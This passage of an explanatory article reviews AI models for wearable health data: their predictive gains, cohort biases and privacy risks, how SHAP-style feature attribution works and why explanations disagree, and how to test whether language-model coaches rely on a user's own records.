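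*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's SensorFM, which is larger still. It was trained on more than one trillion minutes of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users and tested on 13,985 other people. It beat a model that used only demographic data on 24 of 30 tasks. The demographic model was already strong on insulin resistance and several measures of heart risk, and only the largest versions of SensorFM could be expected to beat it there.

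Part of that strength is circular, because three of the outcomes were standard heart-risk scores, which doctors calculate partly from age and sex. A model given a person's age and sex therefore already has part of the answer. Many of the other outcomes came from questionnaires or participants' own reports of their diagnoses.

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller gain from a wearable-based "health age", which raised the C-index for new heart and metabolic disease from 0.6485 to 0.6541.

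External validation is the weakest part of this evidence. Thapa and colleagues kept the Sleep Heart Health Study out of the first stage of SleepFM's training, then adjusted the model with data from 3,291 of the study's participants and tested it on 2,000 others. It predicted stroke with a C-index of 0.81. This result shows that SleepFM adapts well to a new site when local data is available, but not how well it would predict without that adjustment.

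SleepFM did undergo a fully external test for classifying sleep stages. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed stages and false detections, was between 0.70 and 0.78 on the main cohorts, but 0.68 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.55 on another. Erturk and colleagues say they cannot tell how well their model would work on data from other companies' devices, and Narayanswamy and colleagues expect theirs would need adapting.

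### Lifestyle information and high blood pressure

Doctors advise people with high blood pressure to exercise, drink less, stop smoking and sleep well, so information about these habits might help a model identify who has the condition. Benymon (2026) tested this in *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?*, using data from 2017 to March 2020 on 8,024 adults in NHANES, a US government survey that interviews people and examines them in person.

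Participants counted as having hypertension if their measured blood pressure was at least 130/80 or they took medication for it, and 54% met this definition. The baseline models used age, sex, race or ethnicity, education, income, weight, height, BMI and waist size. A second set of models also used 11 lifestyle measures that Benymon derived from 26 survey questions about exercise, sitting, alcohol, smoking and sleep.

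The study compared five types of model, from simple logistic regression to ensembles of decision trees. Benymon trained them on data from 7,221 people and tested them on data from the remaining 803, fitting every data preparation step on the training data alone to prevent leakage.

| Inputs | AUROC across the five model types |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle alone | 0.629–0.648 |
| Age alone | 0.775–0.780 |
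| Full baseline | 0.804–0.810 |
| Change when lifestyle joins the baseline | −0.0028 to +0.0002 |

Benymon repeatedly resampled the 803 test participants and recalculated the difference each time to see whether chance could explain the changes. The 95% interval included zero for all five model types. Calibration was also similar with and without the lifestyle data. The result held when the study defined hypertension by measured blood pressure alone, and when it changed how the models handled the balance of cases.

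The lifestyle answers were informative, with a score of about 0.64, but most of that information overlapped with what the baseline already provided. People who did more vigorous exercise had less hypertension (a correlation of −0.16), but they were also younger and differed in other ways. After Benymon accounted for the risk that the baseline predicted, the correlation shrank to −0.05. The correlation between trouble sleeping and hypertension shrank less, from 0.14 to 0.08.

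The one hint of a benefit came from people who took no blood-pressure medication. In this group, all five model types improved slightly, by 0.0003 to 0.018, and for two of them the interval excluded zero. Treatment could explain the difference, since some people change their habits after a diagnosis and then look healthier on a questionnaire than their history suggests. But this analysis also used a different definition of hypertension, had only 566 test participants, and made five comparisons without correcting for the chance of a false positive. Benymon presents the improvement as a lead for further research.

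The study is of limited use for judging a smartwatch. It used questionnaires, and minute-by-minute records might have added more. It looked at who already had hypertension rather than who would develop it, and Benymon did not validate the models on another cohort.

It also examined whether the five types of model agreed about which inputs mattered. Benymon used SHAP, the common software for feature attribution, to divide each model's output among its inputs, then ranked the inputs by importance and compared the rankings across models. A score of 1 meant the same order and 0 meant no relation. Average agreement was 0.873 for the baseline models and fell to 0.806 when the lifestyle data were added.

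The drop in agreement seems to come from the number of columns the models had to rank, which rose from 19 to 36, rather than from the extra data making their explanations less consistent. On the 19 columns that both sets of models shared, agreement was 0.863, almost unchanged. When Benymon shuffled the lifestyle answers among participants, so that they no longer described the right person, agreement over all 36 columns fell even further, to 0.776. The models ranked the important inputs similarly and differed on the order of the minor ones. All five ranked demographic and social facts first and body measurements second.

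The shuffled answers still received 5.3% of the total attribution, compared with 11.3% for the real ones. An app that lists "your sleep" as a minor factor in someone's risk could therefore be showing them noise.

### Why a good prediction is not yet advice

An input can help predict a health problem even if changing that input would not treat the problem. A slower pace on the stairs may help a model detect an injured leg, but climbing faster will not heal it. Erturk and colleagues' model was good at detecting who took beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, probably because those people had lower heart rates throughout the day. A low resting heart rate is a sign of fitness in most people, but in someone on beta-blockers it may be a sign of treatment for heart disease, so a model could correctly associate it with higher risk. Advising that person to raise their heart rate by stopping the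 drug would be dangerous.

A habit can also affect a disease without helping to predict it, if people with and without the disease report much the same habit. In the NHANES cohort, people with hypertension and people without it had the same median sitting time, 300 minutes a day, and the same average weekday sleep, 7.6 hours. Those figures cannot separate the two groups, and they do not show what would happen if everyone sat less. Benymon stresses that the findings do not mean lifestyle is unimportant to health.

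A recommendation needs an estimate of what would happen if the person followed it and if they didn't, which a high AUROC doesn't provide. Similarly, predicting someone's glucose response to a meal doesn't show that a diet based on such predictions improves their health.

Ranking different people correctly also does not show that a model can follow one person over time. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that models of a population are different from forecasts for an individual. Erturk and colleagues tested some changes within a person, such as those between healthy weeks and weeks with an infection, but did not design their model to forecast illness.

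### Who is in the cohorts

People in wearable studies have usually bought the device and agreed to share its data. In Apple's cohort, 62% were men, 79% identified as white and 6% as Black, and the average age was 41. Google's cohort had a larger share of women than the US population. In the wearable data that Lee and colleagues took from All of Us, a large American research programme, 70.5% of participants were women. These cohorts are unrepresentative in different ways, so a result that holds in one may not hold in another.

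The rules for usable data exclude more people. Erturk and colleagues kept only weeks in which participants wore the watch on at least five days, and only participants with at least five such weeks. This makes the data cleaner but removes people who wear a watch irregularly, perhaps because they are ill, work shifts or have lost interest. Those people will still receive advice if they buy the product.

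SleepFM's cohort has the opposite problem. Most of its patients were in a sleep laboratory because a doctor suspected a disorder, so the model's training data include few ordinary sleepers. Its risk estimates could be too high for people without sleep complaints, even if it ranked them correctly by risk.

People don't need to own a device to take part in NHANES, and Benymon's sample was 27% Black and 35% white. But the study did not report the models' accuracy by sex, age or ethnic group. Average accuracy across the whole sample can hide poor performance in a group that makes up 5% of it.

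### What the data can reveal

Predicting pregnancy from watch data can help a woman who wants to know whether she is pregnant, but it can also expose a pregnancy she wants to keep private. Erturk and colleagues' combined model detected pregnancy with an AUROC of 0.92 and estimated age to within 2.5 years on average. It identified sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, although the watch uses age and sex to calculate some of its metrics, which may have revealed the answer to the model. An employer or insurer with access to such data could try to infer facts that the wearer never disclosed.

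Collecting less data reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) proposes a model that uses only step counts, partly to protect privacy, and applies it to more than 20 health risks. If step counts alone can predict those risks, step counts are sensitive data too.

Removing names does not make the records anonymous. Device makers and fitness networks used to say that sharing activity data was safe once they had removed the identifiers, a claim that *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* tested in 2018. In *Slice it up* (2023), researchers used a short stretch of a smartwatch user's health data to find the same person's other records in a dataset without names, and judged the method effective. *Navigating open data sharing and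 privacy*, a review of such experiments, reports that all the wearable studies it covered re-identified people with high accuracy, even from small fragments of data.

This kind of matching works only if whoever attempts it already holds some data that they know belongs to the target, such as a workout posted online under a real name. An employer that runs a fitness scheme, or an app company that buys a second dataset, can easily meet this condition.

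More recently, researchers have studied whether a trained model can expose the people in its training data, for example by revealing whether a particular person took part. Participation may be sensitive if the cohort consists of patients with heart failure. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested this risk with four types of model and five public collections of ECGs. They set the test to wrongly identify about 1% of outsiders as participants.

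| What the attacker could see | Two small collections | Largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (the model's numerical summary of each ECG) | 14–100% of participants detected | 6–28% |
| Only a single score for each ECG | 0–80% | 0–14% |

The ranges cover the four types of model. Detection reached 100% for the two that learn by comparing recordings with one another, and hiding their embeddings reduced it. The other two learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a recording, and for them the single score often revealed more than the embeddings did. Detection was generally much lower with larger and more varied training data. The attacker needed ECGs from the person in question and, for the embedding attack, from some known participants.

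These rates might be lower in a more ordinary case. The outsiders in the test came from other ECG collections, so the attack may have relied partly on differences in equipment or hospital. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that revealing which hospital supplied the data is itself a privacy problem.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces mostly false matches when few of the people checked took part in the study. Suppose 100 residents of a town of 100,000 took part, and an attacker checks everyone. At a detection rate of 28%, the attacker would identify 28 participants and wrongly flag 999 other people. The attack is much more informative about someone the attacker already suspects took part.

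The other risk is that a model might reproduce information from a person's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that was trained on hospital records and could continue a patient's history from its first entries. The researchers removed every direct mention of diagnoses of infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness, then checked whether the model would still reveal them.

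Given only a patient's age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, and never confidently enough to meet the researchers' threshold. With the first 50 codes of the patient's record, the AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. For mental illness, 72% of the model's confident predictions were correct, but they identified only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. The researchers also tried to detect whose records had been in the training data and found no statistically significant difference between those patients and others.

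A correct guess may come from medical knowledge rather than memorised records. One patient's record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. To distinguish memorisation from medical knowledge, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If the prediction disappears after a small change in age, the model has probably memorised an individual, but if it stays much the same for people of similar age, the model is using a general pattern. The examples they show mostly fit a general pattern.

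The study covered one model and one hospital database, so it can't rule out memorisation in other models. It also singles out patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, who would be easier to identify if a model memorised their records.

This applies to models such as Apple's and Google's, which learn from participants' records, but not directly to a chatbot that only reads a user's data to write an answer. Apple's researchers withheld their model because of the terms of participants' consent.

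### Training methods that protect participants

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. A server sends the current model to each phone, which adjusts it using its owner's data and sends back only the parameter changes. The server combines the changes from many phones into a new version, then repeats the process.

Federated learning can reduce accuracy because people's data differs. One person's phone may record mostly runs and another's mostly office days, so their adjustments change the shared model in conflicting ways. Chembakassery and colleagues' federated model reached 68% accuracy, but its F1 score was 0.60 when every activity counted equally, which suggests that it did worse on the rarer ones. Their strict test also lowered the score, so the figures don't show how much of the loss came from federated learning.

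They call their system privacy-preserving because raw sensor data never leaves the device. This prevents thieves from stealing that data from the central server, but it doesn't protect against the attacks Wang and colleagues tested, which target the finished model.

Differential privacy addresses the finished model. It limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. For any possible result, the following must hold:

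P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an attacker who sees the model learns very little about whether that person took part. To achieve this, developers cap how far each person's data can move the model's parameters, then add random noise.

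The noise reduces accuracy, most of all for small groups. A simpler task, publishing how many people in a group have diabetes, shows why. With ε at 0.1, a standard way of meeting the limit adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. An error of 14 is less than 1% of the true number if 2,000 people in the group have diabetes, but larger than the true number if 10 do.

Training a model is more complicated than counting, and the loss of accuracy depends on ε, the size of the cohort and the design of the model. But as with counting, a pattern shared by a million people will survive the noise, while one shared by only fifty may not. The cap also removes more from unusual records, because they would otherwise change the parameters most.

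Patients like those over 85 in the hospital data have the most to gain from protection because their records are easiest to recognise, but they are also likely to lose the most accuracy. Reporting only the average loss would hide this, so users and clinicians should ask developers for accuracy in each group, with and without the protection.

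## Working out what each input contributed

Someone whose watch gives them a body age above their real age may want to know which readings raised it. Some scores are simple enough to check with a calculator. Others come from models with too many parameters for anyone to follow the arithmetic, so researchers use feature attribution to divide the output among the inputs.

### A score that anyone can recalculate

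Coachable Health Age is one of the simple ones. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Google, published its full formula in November 2026. The formula starts from a person's actual age and adds or subtracts years:

years added = (1 / 0.1) × (w₁ log HR₁ + w₂ log HR₂ + …)

HR stands for hazard ratio, the rate at which a disease appears in people with a given reading divided by the rate in people at a reference level. A hazard ratio of 1.2 means the rate is 20% higher. A reading at the reference level has a hazard ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it adds nothing. The 0.1 converts risk into years, on the assumption that the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age.

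The four core inputs are daily steps, resting pulse, hours of sleep and weekly active minutes, in which vigorous exercise counts double. These overlap, since people who walk a lot also get active minutes from it and tend to have a lower pulse. Lee and colleagues therefore measured how strongly the four risks were correlated in 2,780 people and set the weights, w, below 1 so that the formula would not count the same advantage twice.

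Here is the calculation for an invented person:

| Input | Reading | Reference level | Hazard ratio | Weight | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 6,000 | 8,000 | 1.29 | 0.48 | +1.22 |
| Resting pulse | 68 | 60 or lower | 1.06 | 0.71 | +0.44 |
| Sleep | 5.5 hours | 6 to 9 hours | 1.10 | 0.88 | +0.80 |
| Active minutes | Under 115 | Under 115 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

For steps, the formula multiplies the hazard by 0.88 for each extra 1,000. This person is 2,000 short, which gives 1/0.88², or 1.29. The logarithm of that is 0.256, and 0.256 × 0.4773 × 10 is 1.22 years. The four inputs together add about 2.5 years, so a 45-year-old would have a health age of 47.5. Without the correction for overlap, the same readings would add 4.1 years. (These totals come from putting the readings into the published equations. Lee and colleagues do not give this example.)

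The zero for active minutes is easy to misread because the reference level is the least active group, so inactivity adds no years and exercise subtracts years. If this person reached 500 active minutes a week, the formula would take off 2.7 years. Raising their steps to 9,000, where the benefit stops growing, would take off 1.8. An app that told them to work on the input with the largest contribution would choose steps, even though increasing active minutes could take off more years.

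Errors in the data pass straight through the formula. VO2 max is an optional input with a weight of 1, and every 3.5 units below the level expected for a person's age, sex and weight add 1.28 years. Suppose someone's true VO2 max is 42 and their watch reads 13% too low, the average size of error that Lambe and colleagues found in Apple Watches. The watch shows 36.5, and that error alone adds 2.0 years:

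(5.46 / 3.5) × log(1 / 0.88) × 10 = 1.99

This too is a calculation from the formula, not a result in the paper. A reading 12 units too low, an error within the limits of agreement for Google's own Pixel Watch 3, would add more than four years. Another optional input is a yes-or-no prediction of insulin resistance from a separate model. A "yes" adds 6.9 years, so one wrong prediction would outweigh everything in the table.

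The hazard ratios also come from studies of different diseases. The ratio for steps comes from research on diabetes, the one for pulse from research on heart failure, and those for sleep and active minutes from research on heart and circulatory disease. The ratio for VO2 max is for death from any cause. The formula converts them all to years using a single figure for how mortality rises with age. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a "year" from too little walking and a "year" from too little sleep refer to different risks.

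### Does a year of health age mean a year?

Lee and colleagues tested the score on people in the All of Us research programme who had no heart or metabolic disease at the start. Its gain over age, sex and BMI was small (a C-index of 0.6541 instead of 0.6485). The gain was twice as large among people under 50, for whom age is a weaker predictor of risk.

Each extra year of health age went with a 2% higher rate of new disease, after the researchers accounted for age, sex and BMI. The formula's own scale would suggest an increase nearer 10%. The comparison is loose, because that scale refers to death and because accounting for BMI removes some of the effect of inactivity, but the gap is a reason not to take the years literally. People who later developed high blood pressure had started with a health age 0.3 years below their real age on average, compared with 0.4 years below for those who stayed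 free of disease.

This test also provides little evidence about resting pulse. The researchers used each day's lowest heart rate as a stand-in, and it averaged 55 beats per minute, so most participants must have been under 60, the threshold below which pulse adds nothing.

In another cohort, the score had a correlation of 0.51 with a standard measure of heart health. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to estimate a health age directly from wearable data, the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.21. Some of the formula's advantage came from overlapping data, since two of the seven parts of the heart-health measure were sleep and active minutes from the same devices. The formula's correlation with a measure made up of BMI, blood pressure and blood tests was 0.36. A published formula also gives the same answer every time, which a language model may not.

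### Projecting a change of habits

A health age describes the present. To recommend a change, Lee and colleagues needed to project what would happen if a person made it, so they built a second system, the Sensor World Model, which forecasts a person's readings week by week. They trained it on 2.28 million weeks of data from about 97,000 Fitbit users.

The model treats steps, sleep and minutes of cardio exercise as actions that a person can choose. It treats resting pulse, heart-rate variability and most other readings as states that follow. A neural network compresses each week's states into 128 numbers, called z here, and the model then predicts the next week:

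z(next week) = z(this week) + F × (z(this week) − z(last week))

F is a grid of numbers that the model computes from the person's current state and planned actions. The forecast continues the latest change in the readings, which the planned habits strengthen, weaken or redirect. If two weeks' readings were identical, the bracket would be zero and the model would forecast no change, whatever the person planned to do. Real readings always differ a little, but some of that difference is measurement noise, and the forecast builds on the noise too.

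A planning program runs the forecast for many combinations of habits. For each one it compares the health age after 12 weeks with the health age if the person carried on as before, then discounts the gain for effort:

score = years gained / (1 + effort)

Effort depends on how much the person's habits usually vary. Raising the step count by two of their usual standard deviations counts as an effort of 2², or 4, so the program divides the predicted gain by 1 + 4, or 5. For one participant, it chose a plan with a predicted gain of 1.3 years over the most demanding option, which had a predicted gain of 6.7 years.

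Part of any projected gain comes from the health-age formula itself. Steps and sleep are inputs to it, so a plan to walk 9,000 steps instead of 6,000 lowers the score by 1.8 years even if nothing in the body changes.

The researchers then asked experts whether the projections made for better advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two 12-week plans for each of 49 people, one using the health age and projections and one using only the person's past data. Five lifestyle coaches and five clinicians compared the plans without knowing which was which. The coaches preferred the plan with projections in 71.4% of comparisons. The clinicians judged the exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of plans with projections and 97.6% of plans without, a difference that chance could explain.

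The widest gap was on whether a plan compared the benefits of changing with the results of carrying on as before. Coaches said that 73.5% of the plans with projections did this, compared with 5.7% of the others. But only the plans with projections had figures for that comparison, so the ratings show that the coaches liked having figures and don't establish whether the figures were right. Nobody in the study followed any of the plans. The clinicians doubted some of the figures and thought gains of four to five years in 12 weeks were too optimistic. Some plans also told people who were already very active but short of sleep to walk even more.

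The model's projections could be wrong even though its forecasts are good. It explained 88% of the variation in resting pulse, compared with 71% for repeating the last known value, but in that test it used people's actual habits from those weeks. Its "what if" projections are about habits people did not have, so there is no record to check them against.

A chest infection raises a person's pulse and keeps them at home, so weeks with few steps are also weeks with a high pulse. A model trained on such weeks may project that walking more will lower the pulse, even though the pulse fell because the person recovered. Lee and colleagues name diet, medication, illness and stress as possible hidden causes of such patterns. They describe the projections as associations in observed data, not established effects of changing behaviour, and call for randomised trials.

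### Shapley values

Most prediction models have no hazard ratios to read off, so researchers usually calculate each input's contribution with the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Feature attribution treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a model puts the average person's risk of diabetes at 10% and one user's at 22%. Its only inputs are pulse and sleep. With just the user's pulse filled in, the model gives 16%, and with just their sleep it gives 12%. The 12 extra points divide differently depending on which input comes first:

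| Order | Pulse adds | Sleep adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, then sleep | 6 | 6 |
| Sleep, then pulse | 10 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 4 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For d inputs, the formula is:

φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

S is any group of inputs without input j, v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are filled in, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the definition and states its most useful property, that the values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Here, 8 + 4 = 22 − 10.

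Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP relies on shortcuts. One version, TreeSHAP, computes exact values for models made of decision trees. Another, KernelSHAP, approximates the values for any model.

Every Shapley value depends on whom the user is compared with. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the user's value and the average. Suppose each hour of lost sleep adds 2 points of risk, and a user sleeps 6.5 hours. Their sleep adds 1 point when they are compared with people who average 7 hours but subtracts 1 point when they are compared with shift workers who average 6, even though the model and the user's risk are the same in both cases.

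### How correlated inputs share the credit

The formula needs a prediction with some inputs missing, but most models can't run with blanks, so the software has to fill them in. The two main ways of doing this can give different answers.

A hypothetical model receives resting pulse and step counts, but its risk score depends on pulse alone. Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from the average, with the sign reversed for steps, so 1 means one standard deviation fewer steps than average. People who walk little tend to have a high pulse, and the correlation between the two inputs is 0.6. One user has a value of 1 for both inputs and a risk score of 1, compared with an average score of 0.

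The marginal convention fills in a missing pulse with values from everyone. The conditional convention uses only values from people with a similar step count, whose pulse averages 0.6 if pulse and step count are linearly related.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Score with steps only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score with pulse only | 1 | 1 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
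| **Credit to steps** | **0** | **0.3** |
| **Credit to pulse** | **1** | **0.7** |

Under the conditional convention, steps add 0.6 when they come first and nothing when they come second, which averages 0.3.

Both conventions have defenders. The marginal answer accurately describes the model, whose output would stay the same whatever the step count. Anyone who knew only this user's steps could still guess that the score was above average, so the conditional answer is accurate about the information the step count carries. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two answers agree only when the inputs are independent, which watch data hardly ever is.

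The marginal convention mixes one person's readings with another's, which can produce someone who could not exist, such as a person with 25,000 daily steps and no active minutes. The training data included no such people, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that these combinations can make attributions misleading when inputs are strongly correlated. The conditional convention avoids this problem, but it requires estimating how all the inputs depend on one another, which is hard with dozens of them. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal convention by default. Developers who keep this default are choosing between the two conventions, perhaps without realizing it.

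A third approach uses assumptions about cause. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. If walking lowers the pulse, steps come first, and in the example they get a credit of 0.6 under conditional filling. If a heart condition raises the pulse and makes walking tiring, pulse comes first and steps get no credit. Steps can thus get a credit of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 for the same user and the same score.

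None of these numbers predicts what would happen if the user walked more. The score would not change unless months of walking lowered their pulse, and the size of that effect has to come from a trial or other evidence about causes. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Benymon expressed the same reservation about the SHAP values in the NHANES study. An app that turns "low steps raised your risk" into "walk more to lower it" adds a causal claim that the attribution did not contain, even if the advice is good.

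### How often explanations disagree

*Longitudinal Multimodal Sensing of Physical Activity and Well-Being in Older Adults* (Di Martino, Campana and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 66 people, with an average age of 73, for several months. They wore a Garmin watch and slept on a sensor that detects interrupted breathing. The researchers trained three types of model on three tasks and listed the 15 most important inputs for each. The table shows how many of the 15 each pair of models had in common.

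| Task | Logistic regression and random forest | Random forest and neural network | Neural network and logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day's activity | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Sleep duration | 6 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Severity of sleep apnoea | 11 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

A patient who asked which inputs mattered most in predicting sleep apnoea would have got much the same list from the regression and the forest (a collection of decision trees), and an almost entirely different one from the neural network. Yet all three models were about equally accurate, at around 50% averaged over the three grades of severity, where guessing would give 33%.

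These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The apnoea models had 139 inputs, many of them versions of the same measurement, such as its three-day and seven-day averages. Two models could rely on different versions of the same measurement and appear to have no inputs in common. The researchers also used a different attribution method for each type of model, and they suggest that the approximations in KernelSHAP explain part of the neural network's odd list.

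Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, avoided the second problem by using SHAP throughout. The study covered 24 datasets from many fields and compared explanations only where two models had made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones.

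The reason is that a linear model can't represent an interaction. Suppose poor sleep raises the risk of some disease only in people who also drink heavily. A tree-based model can learn that rule and attribute the effect to the two inputs together. A linear model has to spread the effect over sleep, alcohol and anything else correlated with them, and more data won't change this. However, Thackshanaramana's definition of "the same prediction" is lenient. The two models only had to agree on a yes or no, so one might have put the risk at 51% and the other at 95%. If two models gave the same number for every possible person, their Shapley values would be identical too.

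Different methods can also give different answers for the same model. The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which makes many small changes to one person's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of loan decisions, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them differently. The input that LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because it would create a third ranking that neither method produced.

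Even the way a developer stores an input can change how much it appears to contribute to a prediction. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the set-up, kept the same prediction and had a large change in their SHAP values. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. On this evidence, an app's claim that age mattered more than sleep is more reliable than a claim that age added exactly four points.

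Results like Patel's, and the fairly consistent rankings across model types in Benymon's study, show that disagreement is not universal. It seems worst where inputs duplicate one another or interact, and both are common in wearable data.

### Checking an attribution against the model

One way to test whether an attribution is faithful is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to wristband recordings of 61 epileptic seizures in 37 patients.

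The researchers compared two approaches. In the first, a neural network received summary figures, such as the average and maximum heart rate, and they used SHAP to rank the figures by how much each contributed to the output. In the second, a more powerful network received the raw signals. The researchers split each signal into components that a doctor would recognise, then weakened as many as they could without changing the network's output. They treated the remaining components as important.

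Both approaches ranked sudden movement and heart rate highest, as expected for seizures that make the limbs jerk. They differed on sweating, which the sensor measures as the skin's electrical conductance. Sweating came third in the component ranking and sixth in the SHAP ranking, behind four separate heart-rate figures. The two rankings describe different networks, so both could be right.

Removing the top SHAP input reversed 36.1% of the first network's decisions, while removing the top component reversed only 9.7% of the second network's. Removing six components reversed 38.2%. Kuschel and colleagues conclude that the second network relies on several signals at once, so losing one does little harm. That is plausible, but the 9.7% figure could also mean that the ranking missed the decisive signal. This is less likely because removing all the components ranked as unimportant reversed no decisions.

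Skin temperature also had some influence on the second network, which is suspicious because doctors know of no link between skin temperature and seizures that a wristband could use. The researchers suggest that hospital blankets over patients' wrists may have affected the readings. If so, the network had learned a pattern specific to the ward that would be useless at home.

### Readable models or explanations added afterwards

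Some researchers conclude that medicine should use models that people can read directly. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations, which are added afterwards, are approximations that can be inconsistent or misleading. With a readable model, doctors can compare the reasoning itself with medical knowledge. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) adds that SHAP and similar tools only describe an opaque model, which still makes the predictions. It proposes converting the opaque model into a nomogram, a printed chart on which a doctor adds up points for each risk factor.

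Readable models are already in wide use. New Zealand's PREDICT formula estimates the risk of a heart attack, stroke or related illness within five years from 12 facts about the patient and three interactions between them. According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), about a third of the country's primary care practices use it, and they have assessed more than 500,000 people.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. In Kuschel and colleagues' seizure test, a readable linear model was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a network that used raw signals. That is too much accuracy to give up for a clearer explanation. But the linear model was simpler than the network and also had less information, because it received only one average per component for each minute of recording, which left out the rhythm and timing of the movements. With better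 inputs, the gap might be smaller.

The accuracy gap between opaque and readable models is often smaller when the inputs are ordinary clinical facts. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compared two ways of improving a checklist hospitals use to identify patients likely to fall. An opaque model scored highest, but a readable one was much better than the existing checklist and fitted into the software nurses already had.

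*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts the criticism that these explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning and cannot "solve" the problem of opacity. It argues that they still help clinicians see how a system behaves, catch some of its errors and justify decisions based on it. The skin-temperature finding supports this argument, since no accuracy figure would have revealed it.

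*Data over dialogue* (2025) replies that the purpose of such explanations is often unclear, because a developer, a doctor and a patient need different ones. Some are useless, and others may push people towards worse decisions. Experiments on users are needed to show whether explanations help the people who read them. But TreeSHAP's values are exact, which weakens the complaint that post-hoc explanations are mere approximations. The values still depend on the reference group and on how the software fills in missing inputs. Developers could state both choices next to the result, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so.

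The choice also depends on the product. A health age built from steps and sleep gains little from being opaque, and the published formula lets users find its weak points. No readable model is yet about as accurate as one that works from a raw pulse signal, so the realistic options are to add an explanation afterwards or give none.

The two camps can also work together. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to improve a readable model instead of to defend an opaque one. They wanted to predict falls and related injuries from the records of 245,614 Scottish patients over 50. A standard statistical model with 58 inputs reached a C-index of 0.805, and an opaque model made of decision trees reached 0.820. They then used SHAP to look for patterns the standard model had missed, such as drugs whose apparent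 effect on the risk of falling differed between people under and over 65.

Adding those patterns to the standard model raised its C-index to 0.815, closing two-thirds of the gap with the opaque model. The researchers tested the improved model only on other patients from the same region. It also contains 221 interactions between inputs, so a doctor could print out all its weights but would find it hard to explain a single patient's score from them.

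## Testing whether advice depends on the person's own data

Feature attribution works best on a model that turns a fixed list of numbers into one result. A language-model coach takes in months of records and returns paragraphs of advice, and outsiders can rarely inspect the underlying model. Researchers therefore change the records and check whether the advice changes.

### Four tests

Suppose Nadia asks a coach whether to do a hard run today. Her records are normal except for her resting pulse, which is 70 instead of her usual 56, and the coach advises rest. A tester then asks the same question 20 times under each of four conditions. The table shows how often two coaches advise rest. Nadia, the coaches and the numbers are invented.

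| Test | What the tester changes | Advice to expect if it depends on her data | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Nothing | Rest | 18 | 18 |
| Alter a reading that should matter | Pulse back to 56 | Run | 3 | 17 |
| Alter a reading that should not matter | Steps on one day last spring, from 8,000 to 8,100 | Rest | 17 | 18 |
| Swap in another person's record | A well-rested runner of the same age | Run | 2 | 18 |

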